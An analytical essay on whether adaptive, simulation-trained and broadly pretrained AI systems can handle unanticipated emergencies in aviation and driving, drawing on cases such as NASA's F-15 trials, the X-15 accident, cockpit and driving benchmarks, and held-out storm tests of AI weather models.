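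FALCON, a system from Caltech and Nvidia, is meant to anticipate turbulence as well as react to it. *FALCON* (Lale, Renn and colleagues, 2024) represents the changing airflow as a combination of frequencies. According to Caltech's *AI Trained Vehicles Can Adjust to Extreme Turbulence on the Fly*, the system learns how turbulent wind can change over time and uses that knowledge to adjust its control of a drone to suit current conditions. Anima Anandkumar, one of the developers, says in Tech Briefs' *AI Helps UAVs Predict Oncoming Turbulence* that a few frequencies can describe the wind, so the system can learn from less data than model-free methods, which learn control actions without a model of the airflow. She adds that extreme turbulence builds up, which makes the change predictable.

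FALCON's designers chose both assumptions with turbulence in mind. A control cable can snap without warning, leaving the system no build-up to learn from, and the frequencies that describe gusts well may not suit a broken wing. In the workshop version of the work, Lale and colleagues tried to stabilise an airfoil, or wing section, in extreme turbulence. That is a demanding control problem, but solving it would not show how a complete aircraft copes with a failed sensor or engine.

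*Differentiable Physics-Informed Adaptive Koopman Control for Stable Flight under Unknown Disturbances* (2025) reports a more recent test that combined two disturbances. A small drone hovered with a swinging payload that its basic model did not include, while a fan produced gusts of up to 6.0 metres per second. The controller without adaptation left a steady height error of 17.7 cm. A simpler adaptive method, which fitted a straight-line model to recent measurements, lagged behind the changing forces and left an error of 9.8 cm. The paper's adaptive method had a typical height error of 1.1 cm. Adaptation can evidently handle a combination of disturbances that the basic model omits, at least when their joint effect is a force that the controller can estimate and the motors are strong enough to oppose. However, the drone was hovering, and airliners respond more slowly than small drones and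 can do much more harm when they fail.

### NASA's trials on the F-15

NASA tested adaptation on a much larger aircraft in 2006. Engineers held the left stabilator of a modified F-15B in place during flight. The stabilators are the movable tail surfaces that provide most of this aircraft's control in pitch and roll. With one stuck, a pitch command produced only half the expected pitching force and also made the aircraft roll, and the roll response was larger than the pitch response.

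The controller compared the aircraft with a reference model. Three small neural networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, updated their weights 80 times a second to reduce the error. The engineers set limits on the weights and made the networks ignore errors inside a "dead zone", set at 120% of the errors seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres. Without a dead zone, the networks would have adapted constantly to small errors.

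Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). With no failure, the ratings were 2 or 3. With a stuck stabilator and no adaptation, one pilot rated the two parts of the task 6 and 5 on his first attempt. When he repeated the task on a later date, he rated both parts 3, because he had learned to fly the damaged aircraft himself. The other ratings without adaptation were between 2 and 4, which left the networks little room to improve the handling.

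Adaptation did not help consistently. In one case it cut the unwanted roll response to pitch commands by about 30%, and the pilot said the aircraft felt more like the undamaged one. But the other pilot rated precise lateral control at 7 in two of his three tests because of a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation mainly to a weight that fed roll motion into the pitch control. In their model of the aircraft, increasing one of the roll network's weights restored a normal response. That weight had not changed in flight because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation.

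The trial therefore shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of bounded adaptation. Limits on the weights kept the networks from having too much control, but one pitch weight reached its limit, which may have restricted the recovery. The dead zone prevented constant adaptation to small errors but also blocked a useful correction. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recommend a smaller dead zone, balanced against the risk of making the system too sensitive. An engineer has to choose such limits before the event, based on assumptions about how large and how fast its effects will be.

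The stuck stabilator was new to the networks, which needed no recorded examples of it, but the designers had chosen the failure, simulated it and prepared the aircraft for it. The test therefore covered a rare event, and its results are much weaker evidence about events that nobody anticipated. Two pilots and a handful of ratings are also too few to separate the effect of the networks from the effect of practice.

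### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew so high its control surfaces had almost no air to push against. A gain suited to thin air would be far too high at lower altitudes. The MH-96, an adaptive controller on one of the three X-15s, adjusted for this by raising its gain until the aircraft began to oscillate slightly, then lowering it to keep the oscillation small. This earlier method had no stability proof of the kind used in model-reference control.

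The X-15's adaptive flight control system worked well for years. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reviews the 65 flights that used it and finds that it gave nearly the same response across almost all aerodynamic flight conditions, although its designers had not needed accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. Pilots generally did not notice when electronic components failed, partly because the system's gain adapted to compensate. This helped, but such compensation can also hide how little margin remains. The review lists two serious drawbacks: pilot commands and other spurious inputs could reduce the gain at the wrong moment, and the gain sometimes rose too high, which caused motions that grew instead of dying away.

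The aircraft broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, arcing from an experiment that nobody had tested for flight conditions disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Warning lights came on, and Adams reported them. He also switched his main attitude instrument to a mode that pilots used only occasionally. The aircraft drifted off its heading while ground controllers kept telling him he was on course. He reported a spin at 10:34:01.

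The aircraft came out of the spin at 10:34:30 in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a sustained oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft.

The adaptive controller was the immediate cause of the break-up but only part of the cause of the accident. The electrical fault started the sequence, and Barshi and colleagues think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear. Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he changed to manual control, which would probably have prevented the oscillation, but his workload was extremely high. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues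 (2014) call the accident the only one in aerospace to have killed the crew of an aircraft with an adaptive flight control system. Few crewed aircraft have flown with such systems, so the fact that there has been only one such accident is weak evidence of their safety.

Supporters of adaptive control reply that the theory has improved since 1967. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the X-15 and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the surfaces that control pitch and roll. Their reconstruction of the MH-96 lost control in much the same way as the real one. When they replaced it with a modern model-reference controller, the simulated aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre. If a surface reaches the end of its travel, the new controller subtracts the tracking error that this limit causes,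 so it does not keep raising its gains to correct an error that no gain can remove.

This is persuasive evidence that the modern design handles a sudden loss of control effectiveness better. The simulation does not support the further claim by Dydek and colleagues that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. They did not know how the fault affected the controls, so they chose the 80% loss to represent it, and their equations for the new controller include a term for exactly this type of loss. The simulation also leaves out the confusing instrument, the reassurance from the ground and the pilot's workload.

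### Faulty sensors and late corrections

An adaptive controller depends on the measurement of its error. In the roll example, suppose the ailerons are healthy but the sensor reports half the true roll rate. After the first jump, the measured rate follows the same equation as the true rate would if the ailerons had lost half their effect. The controller therefore makes the same correction and raises k towards 2. The measured roll rate returns to 10 degrees per second and the tracking error disappears, but the aircraft is rolling at 20 degrees per second.

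Better tuning cannot solve this problem, because the two faults look the same in the only signal the controller uses. A second sensor can distinguish them if it doesn't share the fault. Smaller measurement errors also matter. Neural-Fly's mean error was 3.7 cm in a 4.2 m/s wind in the tunnel, where cameras tracked the drone, and 7.5 cm outdoors, with satellite positioning and winds of up to 4.9 m/s. The outdoor wind was also less regular, so the sensors may not explain the whole difference. However, O'Connell and colleagues note that aggressive adaptation needs a force measurement with very little noise.

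Adaptation also takes time. The controller in the roll example needed about five seconds to recover. An airliner on final approach typically descends about 3.5 metres a second, so it covers the last 18 metres above the runway in about five seconds. Adaptation is more useful at cruising altitude, where the aircraft can stray from its intended path for a while without hitting anything.

Many uses of AI in aviation lack a prompt error signal. In flight control, a roll-rate sensor shows within a fraction of a second that the aircraft has responded wrongly, but a camera system that mistakes a taxiway for a runway has no correct label to compare with its answer during the approach. A prediction of engine wear may not be checked until an inspection months later. The developer of such a product would have to find a faster signal before using the argument from flight control.

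### Forgetting earlier skills

A system that learns over months also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites parameters that the network needs for earlier tasks. Barari and Barari give the example of a model that diagnoses faults in the CFM56 engines of an airline's Boeing 737s. If the airline buys Airbus A320neos with LEAP-1A engines and engineers continue training the model only on data from the new engines, the model may become good at diagnosing them but lose its ability to diagnose the old ones.

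One remedy, elastic weight consolidation, protects the parameters that mattered most for the earlier task. Training then minimises

L_new(θ) + Σ (c/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_new is the error on the new engines, θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after training on the old ones, and c sets the overall strength of the protection. Fᵢ measures how sensitive the model's results on the old data are to that parameter. Suppose a parameter has the value 1 after the first task, and the new task alone has an error of (θ − 3)²/2, which is lowest at 3. If c × F is 9, the minimum lies at 1.2, so the parameter moves only a tenth of the way. If c × F is 0.1, it moves to about 2.8.

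Another remedy is replay, in which engineers mix stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training. They can also freeze the old network and add a new section for the new task. Neural-Fly avoids the problem similarly, by keeping its learned features fixed and changing only the coefficients in flight.

By default, these methods protect common skills better than rare ones. Fᵢ is an average over the old data, so if ten of 100,000 recorded approaches involve windshear, a parameter that matters only in windshear will usually have a low average and little protection. A replay store of 1,000 randomly chosen approaches would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one of the ten. Engineers can keep every windshear case and give it extra weight, but they can do this only for events they have recorded and recognised as important.

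Barari and Barari present their aviation cases as conceptual studies and report no experimental results. In their engine example, engineers know that a new engine type has arrived, collect data on it and run a new round of training, which is closer to periodic retraining than to adaptation during an event.

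## Judging systems trained on simulated, broader or rule-based knowledge

A model that does not change during flight cannot forget old skills or adapt in the wrong direction, but it must be prepared for emergencies before takeoff. Aviation records contain too few examples for that, so some developers simulate the missing events. Others first train the model on material from far beyond aviation, or combine learning with explicit rules that people can read and check. Each approach has improved performance in tests, mostly on events that people had already anticipated.

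### Training a controller in simulation

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller flies a simulated aircraft and receives a numerical reward for doing well or a penalty for doing badly. A training program then adjusts the controller's parameters so that better-rewarded actions become more likely. Developers use a simulator because training takes a huge number of attempts, many of which end in a crash. If engineers can model an engine failure, they can train the controller on it thousands of times.

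The simulator is only an approximation, however, and a controller can come to depend on its errors. The usual remedy is domain randomisation. Engineers define a whole family of simulated aircraft, with different values for drag, thrust, delays and so on, and draw new values for each practice flight. Training then maximises the average

J = (1/m) × [R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξₘ)]

where ξᵢ is the set of values drawn for flight i and R(ξᵢ) is the reward earned on it. If the real aircraft lies somewhere inside the family, the controller should be able to fly it even though nobody has measured it exactly. In *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the simulator varies a drone's air drag, disturbs its thrust and rotation commands by up to 20% and averages the controller's recent outputs to imitate delays.

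*One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) reports how much variation helps. Researchers trained networks to race small quadcopters through gates, then flew the real drones for 12 seconds at a time. Without randomisation, the drone missed the gates. Randomisation of 10% gave the best results, and performance fell as it rose to 30%. One general network could fly both sizes of drone, but slightly more slowly than networks tuned to each size. A developer who widens the simulated range to include emergencies should therefore expect to lose some performance on normal flights.

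The range also limits what the controller has practised. If the simulator varies the ailerons' effectiveness between 70% and 130% of normal, the controller never practises with a failure that halves it. Engineers can widen the range, but only for quantities that the simulator represents. Before the Heathrow accident in 2008, nobody had a reason to simulate ice breaking loose inside a fuel system, and varying all the other quantities would not have produced it.

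A small gap in training can make a controller unreliable in flight. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a controller whose developers randomised the simulation by up to 30%, which made it robust to errors in the flight model. It still behaved unpredictably in real flight because one of its inputs was the time since the start of the engagement. The controller ran continuously while a human operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so this time soon exceeded every value used in training. The developers concluded that the input had added nothing useful. They also saw the rudder swing continuously from side to side, both in simulation and in flight, and did not confirm the cause.

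These real flights were races and interceptions, the tasks the controllers had practised. They are good evidence that skills can transfer from a simulator to a real aircraft, but not that the controllers would handle an emergency the simulator didn't include.

### Synthetic pictures and generated scenes

A system that relies on cameras also needs pictures of rare events. The simplest way to make them is to insert an object into a real picture. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test models that plan a car's path. It added a pedestrian or a stationary car at a point the vehicle would reach within two seconds and changed nothing else except the shadow, so any difference between the plans for the original and the edited picture must come from the object.

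One of the models, ReCogDrive, barely reacted. The researchers then fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it a little further, on 23,484 edited scenes. In half of them the object blocked the road, and the correct answer was to brake at

a = v²/(2d), up to a limit of 8 m/s²

where v is the speed and d the distance to a point one metre short of the object. A car travelling at 30 km/h with 7 metres available must brake at about 5 m/s². In the other half, the same objects stood out of the way and the correct answer was to drive on. Without those scenes, the model might have learned to brake at any sign of editing.

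| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or car inserted: increase in safe plans when the model can see it | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| Animal inserted, with no animals in the fine-tuning: same measure | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Real picture of a stopped vehicle ahead: safe plans | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Score for ordinary driving | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The result for animals is the most relevant because synthetic pictures of some objects improved the response to other objects. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that unusual situations are endless but call for only a few kinds of behaviour, such as emergency braking, which developers can teach directly. Supporters of adaptive control similarly argue that countless faults produce only a few kinds of unwanted motion.

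The argument applies only partly to aviation. Pilots also have a short list of standard responses, such as abandoning a landing or diverting to another airport. But whereas braking hard is a sensible response to almost anything in front of a slow car, no single manoeuvre is equally safe at every stage of a flight. A model would have to identify the type of event as well as detect that something was wrong. The test also covered only speeds up to 40 km/h and a single four-second plan. Even then, almost half the plans for real pictures were still unsafe. Animals were missing from the fine-tuning data, but the model's general-purpose vision component had presumably seen many of them.

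Generative models go further and create whole scenes. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless cars in several US cities, describes one called the Waymo World Model. The company started with Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large and varied set of videos to generate interactive 3D environments. Waymo then trained it to produce lidar readings (distances measured by laser) as well as camera images. Engineers can change how the car drives, rearrange the road and traffic, or describe a scene in words. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with floating furniture. The system can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo considers this its most realistic method because the footage shows real events.

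The approach assumes that a model trained on videos can produce the right sensor readings and movements for a scene that no Waymo car has recorded. A simulated tornado may look convincing but scatter debris wrongly. Waymo gives no figures on how closely the generated readings match real ones, or on whether practice in generated scenes improves driving in real events of the same kind. Using the same generator for training and testing could also hide its errors. If the generator's elephants always walk slowly, a driving system may pass every simulated test and still fail when a real elephant charges.

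Waymo says the system can create situations its fleet has never observed, such as encounters with elephants or tornadoes, but the videos used to train Genie 3 probably included both. In aviation, such videos could help with hazards a camera can see, such as smoke or a vehicle on the runway. They would not show what happens inside a fuel pipe, so someone still has to work out the physics of hidden faults. Li and colleagues want generators for aviation that produce matching radar, radio and video for rare hazards, with checks on how varied, difficult and plausible the results are. Plausibility will be hardest to check for events nobody has recorded.

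### Why broad training might help

Pretraining means training a model on a very large, general collection of data before training it for a particular task. The model first learns features that are useful for many tasks. A vision model that can already recognise smoke in ordinary photographs may need only a few pictures of smoking engines. A language model absorbs material from textbooks, handbooks and accident reports as it learns to predict the next piece of text. It might then combine facts that no single flight record contains.

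Training data can help a model in an unseen emergency only if the data contained the relevant knowledge, that knowledge applies to the aircraft, and the model acts on it. AviationLMM, a model proposed by Li and colleagues, would try to assemble such knowledge from several kinds of input. A separate encoder would turn each kind into lists of numbers. The system would then match the numbers that belong to the same time and place, combine them into one description of the situation, and generate warnings or advice. One proposed use is a "virtual co-pilot" that alerts the crew within half a second.

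The proposal is still untested, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that models of this type can perform much worse when an input is missing. That is a serious weakness in an emergency, because one electrical failure may disable several sensors and radios at once.

Existing language models already know a good deal about aviation. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested them on 300 multiple-choice questions about regulations, ground operations and complex operational scenarios. The best model answered 82.7% correctly, up from about 75% for the best in early 2025. Aviation professionals scored around 95%, though only a few took part, in an informal quiz at a conference. Choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than carrying out a procedure in a cockpit.

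### Language models in a simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 73 emergency tasks in two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. The tasks included engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that would not extend. The test assumed that a captain was flying while the model read instruments and set switches through software commands. The model had to rely on what it had learned in training, without a handbook or checklist. A run counted as a success only if the model reached every required final setting without breaking any of the handbook's safety rules.

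Each model attempted each task three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, succeeding in 72.6% of its runs, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4% of the tasks. The weakest model succeeded in 12.3% of its runs. In two-thirds of failed runs, the model dealt with the critical part of the emergency but left other steps undone. Many of these omissions were lapses rather than gaps in knowledge, since in 22 of 25 cases where GPT-5.6 Sol left out a step, it carried out that step in another attempt at the same task.

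Other errors came from general knowledge that did not suit the aircraft. When an engine of the Piper caught fire, three of the four models whose reasoning the team examined closed the cowl flap, which controls cooling air, to starve the fire. The Piper's handbook requires the flap to be open. In the Cessna, all four sometimes opened the cabin vents to clear smoke while an electrical fire was still burning, which the handbook forbids. One model left the standby battery connected, so the fire never went out. It read the fire warning five more times, then restored electrical power on the reasoning that the light might stay on until a reset.

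More capable models improved less on the procedures where such mistakes were common than on other tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of its runs on these procedures, compared with 80% on other tasks that weaker models had found equally hard. Broad knowledge therefore does not guarantee knowledge of a particular aircraft, and a plausible reason can lead a model away from the correct procedure.

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connected a language model to the X-Plane flight simulator and had it look up the relevant passages in the manuals before advising the pilot. This should reduce mistakes like the closed cowl flap, because the model is given the correct instruction. But for an event that the manuals do not cover, the model would still depend on its general knowledge.

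None of the emergencies in AeroCopilotBench was novel, since every task came from a published handbook. Yuan and colleagues also say that they cannot rule out that the models had seen these handbooks in training. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a share c of the tasks closely matches training text, and a model succeeds on 90% of those and 40% of the rest. Its overall score is

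0.9c + 0.4(1 − c)

which is 72.5% if c is 0.65. A score of about 73% is therefore compatible with failing most of the tasks that are really new to the model. To separate the two success rates, a tester would need events that happened after the model's training ended, or an invented aircraft with its own handbook.

Yuan and colleagues left the flying to the captain. They cite *PilotBench* (2026), a test in which language models predict an aircraft's flight path under safety limits, as evidence that these predictions get worse when the aircraft is manoeuvring rapidly. Emergencies often involve rapid manoeuvring.

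### Vision-language models on unusual roads

Driving researchers have been stricter about keeping events out of training. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built 17 new classes of scenario for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They include animals crossing, unfamiliar obstacles and completely blocked roads. Each unfamiliar route has a familiar twin at the same place with the same traffic, so the difference in results measures the effect of the unfamiliar element. Five of the seven learned models they tested were:

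| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on unfamiliar routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo (builds on a vision-language model) | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| Orion (includes a language model) | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| TransFuser++ (camera and lidar) | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| HiP-AD (cameras only) | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| PlanT 2.0 (receives the true position of every object) | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

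The average fall for all seven was 22.8%. SimLingo's performance fell despite its pretraining, and Orion lost least but had been the weakest of the five on familiar routes. PlanT had the largest fall even though it received perfect information about objects, so seeing the obstacle was not the only difficulty. In one scenario a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four models that Gerstenecker and colleagues analysed in detail, including the one with lidar, went from almost perfect scores to zero. *BLUE* (2026), a later model built on SimLingo that makes better use of language, raised success on the unfamiliar routes slightly, from 55% to 59%.

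The benchmark's rules forbid training on the new scenarios but allow general pretraining, because tracing the data used to pretrain a large model is impractical. The models were therefore not trained to drive in these scenarios, but SimLingo and Orion may have been pretrained on similar scenes.

Tests on real recordings are somewhat more favourable to broadly trained models. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 unusual scenes, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. They compared three conventional driving models with four that write out their reasoning before they plan. Alpamayo 2, a reasoning model from Nvidia, scored highest at 5.06, while the best conventional model scored 3.52. Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better. Three of the four fit this conclusion,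 but AutoVLA scored 3.13, below two of the conventional models. Most of the average scores were between 3 and 5, a range that represents ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed.

The reasoning may not explain the advantage. Alpamayo 2 carried out every action in its written reasoning in only 14% of the scenes, and even the most consistent model that Wagner and colleagues tested did so in only 50%. When the reasoning and the driving disagreed, the reasoning was usually better. Corrupting the reasoning until it was nonsense also had little effect on the planned path. A sensible explanation from such a model is therefore weak evidence that the model will act sensibly, which matters for any aviation system that justifies its advice to a crew.

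Theodoridis and colleagues found the same gap in their edited scenes. When they inserted a pedestrian, the reasoning of Nvidia's Alpamayo models usually changed to include slowing down or stopping, but most of the plans had too little braking. In the best result for any of the six models, with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, 62% of the plans were still unsafe.

Further training on ordinary driving made the problem worse. Over ReCogDrive's three training stages, its score on a standard driving test rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8, but the safety gain from seeing a stationary car fell from 10.4 points to 4.9 and then 3.3. Part of the first fall may be due to a change in the component that produces the plan. Still, a developer who watched only the standard score would have missed the decline.

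### Learning explicit rules from crash reports

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to combine the broad knowledge of language models with a logical solver that checks it. Their system deals with runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. Gadget's *AI tool takes on airport chaos* gives a recent example. On 12 March 2026 a controller at New York's JFK Airport told the crew of an Air Canada jet to wait before crossing a runway where an EVA Air jet was landing. The crew acknowledged the instruction but began to move, and the controller stopped them just in time.

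Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026), in *World2Rules*, describe how the system learns. A language model reads accident and incident reports and turns each into simple facts, such as "aircraft A is crossing runway R" and "aircraft B is landing on runway R". A vision-language model does the same for pictures of routine traffic at airports, which supply harmless examples. The solver then looks for a set of rules that, together with the facts, implies a danger in every dangerous example and in none of the harmless ones. One of the rules it found amounts to:

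A crosses runway R, and B is landing on R → danger of collision between A and B

Language models make mistakes when extracting facts, so the solver first pairs each report with a routine scene and discards the pair if no rule can tell them apart. It adds the remaining pairs one at a time and keeps a pair only if some set of rules still classifies everything correctly, removing individual examples where necessary. Finally, the system deletes rules that few examples support. After 300 reports, it had 15 rules.

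The test used 38 scenarios, of which 28 were real incursions and 10 were typical cases that the researchers constructed. Together they contained 44 dangerous and 44 harmless examples. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

where the precision P is the share of alarms that are correct and the recall R is the share of dangerous cases that the rules recognise. World2Rules scored 94.0%. It gave no false alarms and recognised 39 of the 44 dangerous cases. Rules that the language model GPT-4o wrote directly from the reports scored 70.4%. A simpler version of the system, without the repeated consistency checks, scored 50.8%. It also gave no false alarms but recognised only about 15 of the dangerous cases.

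The checks clearly helped, but these comparisons prove less than the news coverage suggests. Gadget calls the simpler version symbolic, although it too relied on language and vision models to extract the facts. Wang and colleagues did not test a purely symbolic method. The purely neural competitor was a model released in 2024 that received no routine traffic data, so a current model given that data might do considerably better. The researchers also wrote one set of rules by hand, which classified every test case correctly. They wrote it to confirm that the system's vocabulary could describe the scenarios, so it was not a fair competitor, but its results suggest that experts can cover these particular patterns without machine learning.

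The test was also small. It produced no false alarms in 44 harmless examples, but by the rule of three this shows only that the false-alarm rate is below about 7% per example, and a busy airport has far more harmless situations than dangerous ones. The researchers also entered the test facts by hand, so the result doesn't account for errors the system would make in extracting facts from live data. The rules contain no speeds or times. The team intends to apply them to another model's forecasts of aircraft movements, which could give controllers an earlier warning, but the published test did not include this step.

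The test scenarios were separate from the training reports, but the kinds of event were not new. Wang and colleagues note that the learned rules correspond to recognised categories of incursion. The real cases were also public, including a near-collision at JFK in 2023, so GPT-4o's training data may have included accounts of some of them.

The method could even remove correct information about unusual events. In the last step, it keeps a rule only if the rule explains at least a fifth as many dangerous examples as the best-supported rule. If the best-supported rule explains 100 examples, the method drops a correct rule that explains only 19. The earlier consistency checks can also discard an accurate report of a strange accident, because the solver cannot tell it from a language model's mistake. Engineers could keep such cases for an expert to review instead of deleting them.

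Readable rules make this kind of correction easier than in a neural network, because an expert can see which situations the rules cover and add rules for others. But the experts who set up World2Rules limited its vocabulary to 13 terms, none of which can express an icy runway or a failed radio. Training cannot produce a rule about a condition that the vocabulary leaves out. If such a condition causes the danger, the system may raise no alarm, and a controller could not tell that there was any danger from the system's output.

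## Testing a system on events kept out of its training

The language models tested in a simulated cockpit may have been trained on the handbooks that the emergencies came from, so their answers may have come from memory. A held-out event test rules this out. Testers delete a whole class of events from the training data, retrain the system and measure how well it handles those events. The events are then new to the system, but the testers still know the right answers.

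### How to run a fair test

The class needs a definition that anyone can check against the data, and the testers should fix it before training begins. "Windshear" is too vague, because analysts will disagree about mild cases. "Any approach on which the headwind changed by more than 15 knots within 30 seconds" is precise enough. The testers then:

1. Remove every event in the class and its near relatives, such as the minutes before and after it, other recordings of the same flight and simulated copies. Milder events may stay if the aim is to see whether the system can extrapolate from mild to severe, but the testers must state where they drew the line.
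2. Train a control version after removing the same amount of ordinary data. Otherwise a poor result might only reflect a smaller training set.
3. Train each version several times from different random starting values, because runs on the same data can differ widely on inputs that none of them has seen.
4. Give the same events to a simple baseline, such as the existing software or a fixed rule. If the baseline does as well, learning has added nothing for these events.
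5. Report the results by severity, with the number of events at each level and the false alarms. Mild cases usually outnumber severe ones and dominate any average.

Testing a system on events kept out of its training is expensive, because the developer has to retrain the system from scratch. For a broadly trained system it may be impossible in practice, because the pretraining data are hard to trace.

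### How a random split inflates the score

Developers more often shuffle all their records and set aside a fifth of them for testing. Suppose an archive holds five records from each of 100 windshear encounters. For any record in the test set, the chance that the other four from its encounter are there too is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The model has therefore almost always trained on the same gust, aircraft and runway, recorded a few seconds earlier or later.

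If the model recognises 95% of records from encounters it has partly seen and 40% of those from new encounters, its score on the random split is

0.9984 × 95% + 0.0016 × 40% ≈ 94.9%

An airline's next windshear encounter will be a new one, so the relevant figure is 40%. Testers can measure it by keeping all the records from each encounter together, in either the training set or the test set. The model will still have trained on other windshear encounters, though. To find out what it would do if it had never trained on windshear, testers have to remove every windshear encounter from the training set.

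### A weather model trained without strong storms

The clearest test on events kept out of training comes from weather forecasting. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), a team led from the University of Chicago, tested whether a model whose training data included only weaker tropical cyclones could forecast the most violent ones. They used FourCastNet, an AI model from Nvidia that forecasts the state of the global atmosphere in six-hour steps. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

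Meteorologists rank these storms from Category 1 to Category 5, and a stronger storm has lower air pressure at its centre. The team removed every snapshot from 1979–2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly corresponds to storms of Category 3 and above. They also removed the two snapshots before each of these, because one stage of training uses several consecutive steps. This removed a quarter of the data. They prepared five training sets in all and trained five models on each, starting from different random values. Each of the 25 models took about a week to train on four graphics processors.

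The test covered all 20 storms from 2018–2023 that reached Category 5 strength in ERA5. The team defined that strength as a pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each model started from 51 slightly different versions of the initial weather.

| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A quarter of the snapshots at random, but none with strong storms | About the same |
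| All snapshots with strong tropical storms | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Those with strong storms in the western Pacific | Western Pacific storms intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Those with strong storms in the North Atlantic | The same for North Atlantic storms |

The random removal shows that the smaller training set did not cause the failure. The model trained without strong storms predicted the first day of intensification with some skill, but its predicted storm almost stopped strengthening as the real one approached 988 hPa. When the forecast began after the storm had passed that level, the model predicted it would weaken. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

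Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows the danger of training a model without strong storms. Nearly all the forecasts from models trained on strong storms had Lee's central pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the model trained without them had Lee weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hPa for five days, and nothing in the output indicated that the model was unreliable.

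The problem did not show up in the usual scores either. The restricted model was about as accurate as the full one on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1–2 storms, and it predicted the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well.

The tests on single ocean basins gave the opposite result. A model trained without strong storms from the western Pacific could still forecast one there, because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the full model. Sun and colleagues found this transfer between basins surprising, because the model's inputs implicitly contain information about location, so it could have tied what it learned to particular places.

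Storms outside the tropics often reach pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's, but training on plenty of them did not help the restricted model. Sun and colleagues think this is because a different mechanism drives these storms, so their pressure and wind are related differently. An aviation developer should therefore ask whether the training data contain events with the same cause and course, not only similar readings, even if those events happened on another aircraft or in another region. For example, training on strong engine vibration after a bird strike may not help a model much with strong vibration from a cracked bearing.

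The experiment used one model and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because those models learn in much the same way, but call this speculation. They also found that even the full model violated a basic balance between wind and pressure near the storm's centre. Missing physics alone therefore does not explain why only the restricted model failed on the strongest storms.

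### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Other researchers have tested existing models on weather beyond the historical record without retraining them. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They defined records separately for each place and calendar month, using ERA5 data from 1979–2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 cases of record heat over land, though many neighbouring cases belonged to the same heatwave.

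The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES on ordinary days, but HRES was more accurate on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They also tended to fail on the same events, so agreement between them would have given false reassurance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

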